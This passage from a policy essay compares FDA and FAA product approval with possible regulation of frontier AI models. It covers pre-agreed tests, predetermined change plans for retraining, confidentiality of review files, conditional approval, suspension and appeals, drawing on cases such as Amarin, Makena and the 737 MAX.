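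Salvador proposes finalizing two documents while the model is still training. The regulator would list what the model has to achieve, and the developer would describe the tests that would demonstrate it, in enough detail for officials to judge beforehand whether passing them would be convincing. Reviewers would then repeat a sample of the tests without telling the developer which ones.

Such a list can be exact. Aircraft rules, for example, require the power supply for emergency lights to last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, and it set 32 for the Airbus A380. AI regulators do not yet know enough to write many rules this exact. A specific list may look rigorous but omit the ability that matters most, while a general instruction to "prevent serious harm" would leave the developer guessing what evidence to collect.

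Any advance agreement therefore needs to allow for withdrawal. The FDA can agree in writing that the design of a drug trial is adequate, and can normally withdraw that agreement only if a substantial scientific problem emerges after the trial starts. In 2013 it withdrew its agreement with Amarin, whose purified fish oil had met its trial's goal of lowering triglycerides, a type of blood fat, because other trials had meanwhile cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides with drugs prevented heart attacks. Amarin had to wait for a larger trial, which in 2018 found 25 per cent fewer serious heart and circulatory events among patients taking the drug.

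The FDA had a good scientific reason, but Amarin lost years after doing what the agency had asked. An AI regulator would need a similar exception, because a new kind of attack could suddenly make an agreed test useless. If the regulator could use the exception freely, the agreement would give developers little assurance. Requiring written reasons and new evidence would limit its use without forcing officials to approve a model they had learned was dangerous.

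### Retraining an approved product

Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks the changes could create. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

Suppose a company sells an implant that lets paralysed people move a cursor. The signals drift over time, so the company wants to retrain the decoder every few months. Its plan might allow retraining on new recordings from the same electrodes, as long as the new version selects the right target at least 90 per cent of the time and makes no more than one mistaken click an hour. The company would test each new version on recordings it had not used for training. If a version failed, patients would keep the old one.

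The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A change is a "substantial modification", and requires a new conformity assessment, if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment.

| Change to the decoder | With an FDA-approved plan | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining within the stated limits | The company tests and releases it | No new assessment if the original file describes the change |
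| Retraining that breaks a limit | The plan does not allow its release | New assessment if the change affects compliance |
| Steering a wheelchair as well as a cursor | New application | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

The systems differ most in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the first sale, and a notified body would do so for an implant in Europe. The maker of a hiring tool writes and assesses its own plan, and later decides whether a change fits that plan.

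Small changes can also add up. If the plan lets each new decoder score up to 2 percentage points below the last, accuracy could fall from 95 to 75 per cent over ten updates without any version breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the regulator originally approved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found a related weakness in aviation and warned that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft, but the rule let them assess changes separately and did not adequately cover their combined effects.

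A change plan would suit some updates to frontier models well. For example, an approved plan could have let Anthropic release its new classifier for Fable 5 immediately, provided it blocked at least as many known attacks as the old one and did not reject too many harmless requests.

Further training of the model itself is harder to plan for. A general-purpose model might learn to do things that limits on its original test scores don't cover, such as writing malicious software, whereas a retrained cursor decoder may only become inaccurate. The amount of further training is also a poor guide to the risk it adds. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

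Salvador would require a developer that changes a model during the review to repeat a large sample of the tests. After release, the developer could fix a safety problem while the model stayed in use, but would have to notify the agency and might have to repeat some tests. This avoids leaving a known weakness open during a long review, but the fix could cause a new one. A full retest after every update would catch more problems, but a developer that updates its model each week might never finish testing.

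### Trade secrets and public summaries

A useful file contains information that is valuable to competitors. Salvador would let developers mark the parts they consider proprietary, and notes that the FAA already protects aircraft design data from freedom of information requests. However, outsiders cannot find a reviewer's mistakes if they cannot see the file.

The FDA keeps most of the file confidential but publishes a detailed summary. Anyone can read that the agency was moderately uncertain about the benefit of Flow's headset, and why. An AI regulator could similarly publish each requirement, the pass mark, the result and its reasons for accepting the evidence. It would have to withhold more than the FDA does, because a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers do the same.

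Salvador wants the agency to be able to examine the model's internal workings and repeat any test the developer can run. If the agency keeps its own copy of the model, its computers become another target for thieves. Testing on the developer's machines avoids this, but reviewers then need a way to confirm that they are testing the model customers will use.

### Conditional approval, withdrawal and appeal

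An uncertain regulator can approve a product on condition that its maker supplies more evidence later. The FDA did this in 2011 with Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019, the follow-up trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. Conditional approval gives people a promising product sooner, but the maker has little reason to hurry a study that could end its sales.

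An approval that expires reverses that incentive. Neuracle has to apply to renew its certificate for NEO after five years, so it could lose the right to sell if it delays collecting evidence. Expiry works less well for an implant that patients already depend on, because they still need repairs and software after sales stop.

Conditional approval of a frontier model could mean releasing it in stages, first to a few organisations and then to everyone. Executive Order 14409 envisages early access for "trusted partners", but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the order has no public criteria for choosing them and wants the government's standards institute to publish some. Early users can find faults that testers missed, though a careful hospital or bank may not use a model the way a criminal would.

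After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its acceptable limit. Without a software fix, it expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it judged that these instructions would be enough until July 2019, according to Elias. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The FAA had the power to ground the fleet, but it relied too heavily on the instructions to pilots, which were a temporary measure.

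An automatic suspension above a set level of risk would prevent that kind of delay. It would also stop products whose risk had been overestimated, and risk estimates are much less reliable for AI than for aircraft. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers and the companies that host their models to have a duty to restrict or retire a model if serious harm emerges. Restricting or retiring a published model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

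Developers also need a way to challenge a bad decision. Under the 2020 aviation law, a senior FAA official must answer each appeal in writing, and the head of the agency may review the answer. While the appeal is pending, company representatives may not discuss it privately with FAA staff, and officials must disclose any such conversation. A rule like this would have helped during the talks over Fable, when outsiders could not tell what the company and the government were offering each other.

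The agency, rather than a court, decides the aviation appeal. This keeps technical disputes with engineers, but it also means the agency judges its own work. Courts are more independent, but slower and less expert. Legislators also have to decide whether a product stays available during an appeal. The drug Makena stayed on the market for more than two years after the FDA proposed to withdraw it. A developer whose model is off the market during an appeal could fall behind its competitors even if it wins.

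People other than the developer may also have reason to appeal a decision. A developer will challenge a refusal, but it has no reason to challenge an approval that was too generous. In aviation, anyone affected by a delegate's decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it. For AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests an ombudsman to record complaints from the public. If a complaint alone could suspend an approval, competitors could easily delay one another.
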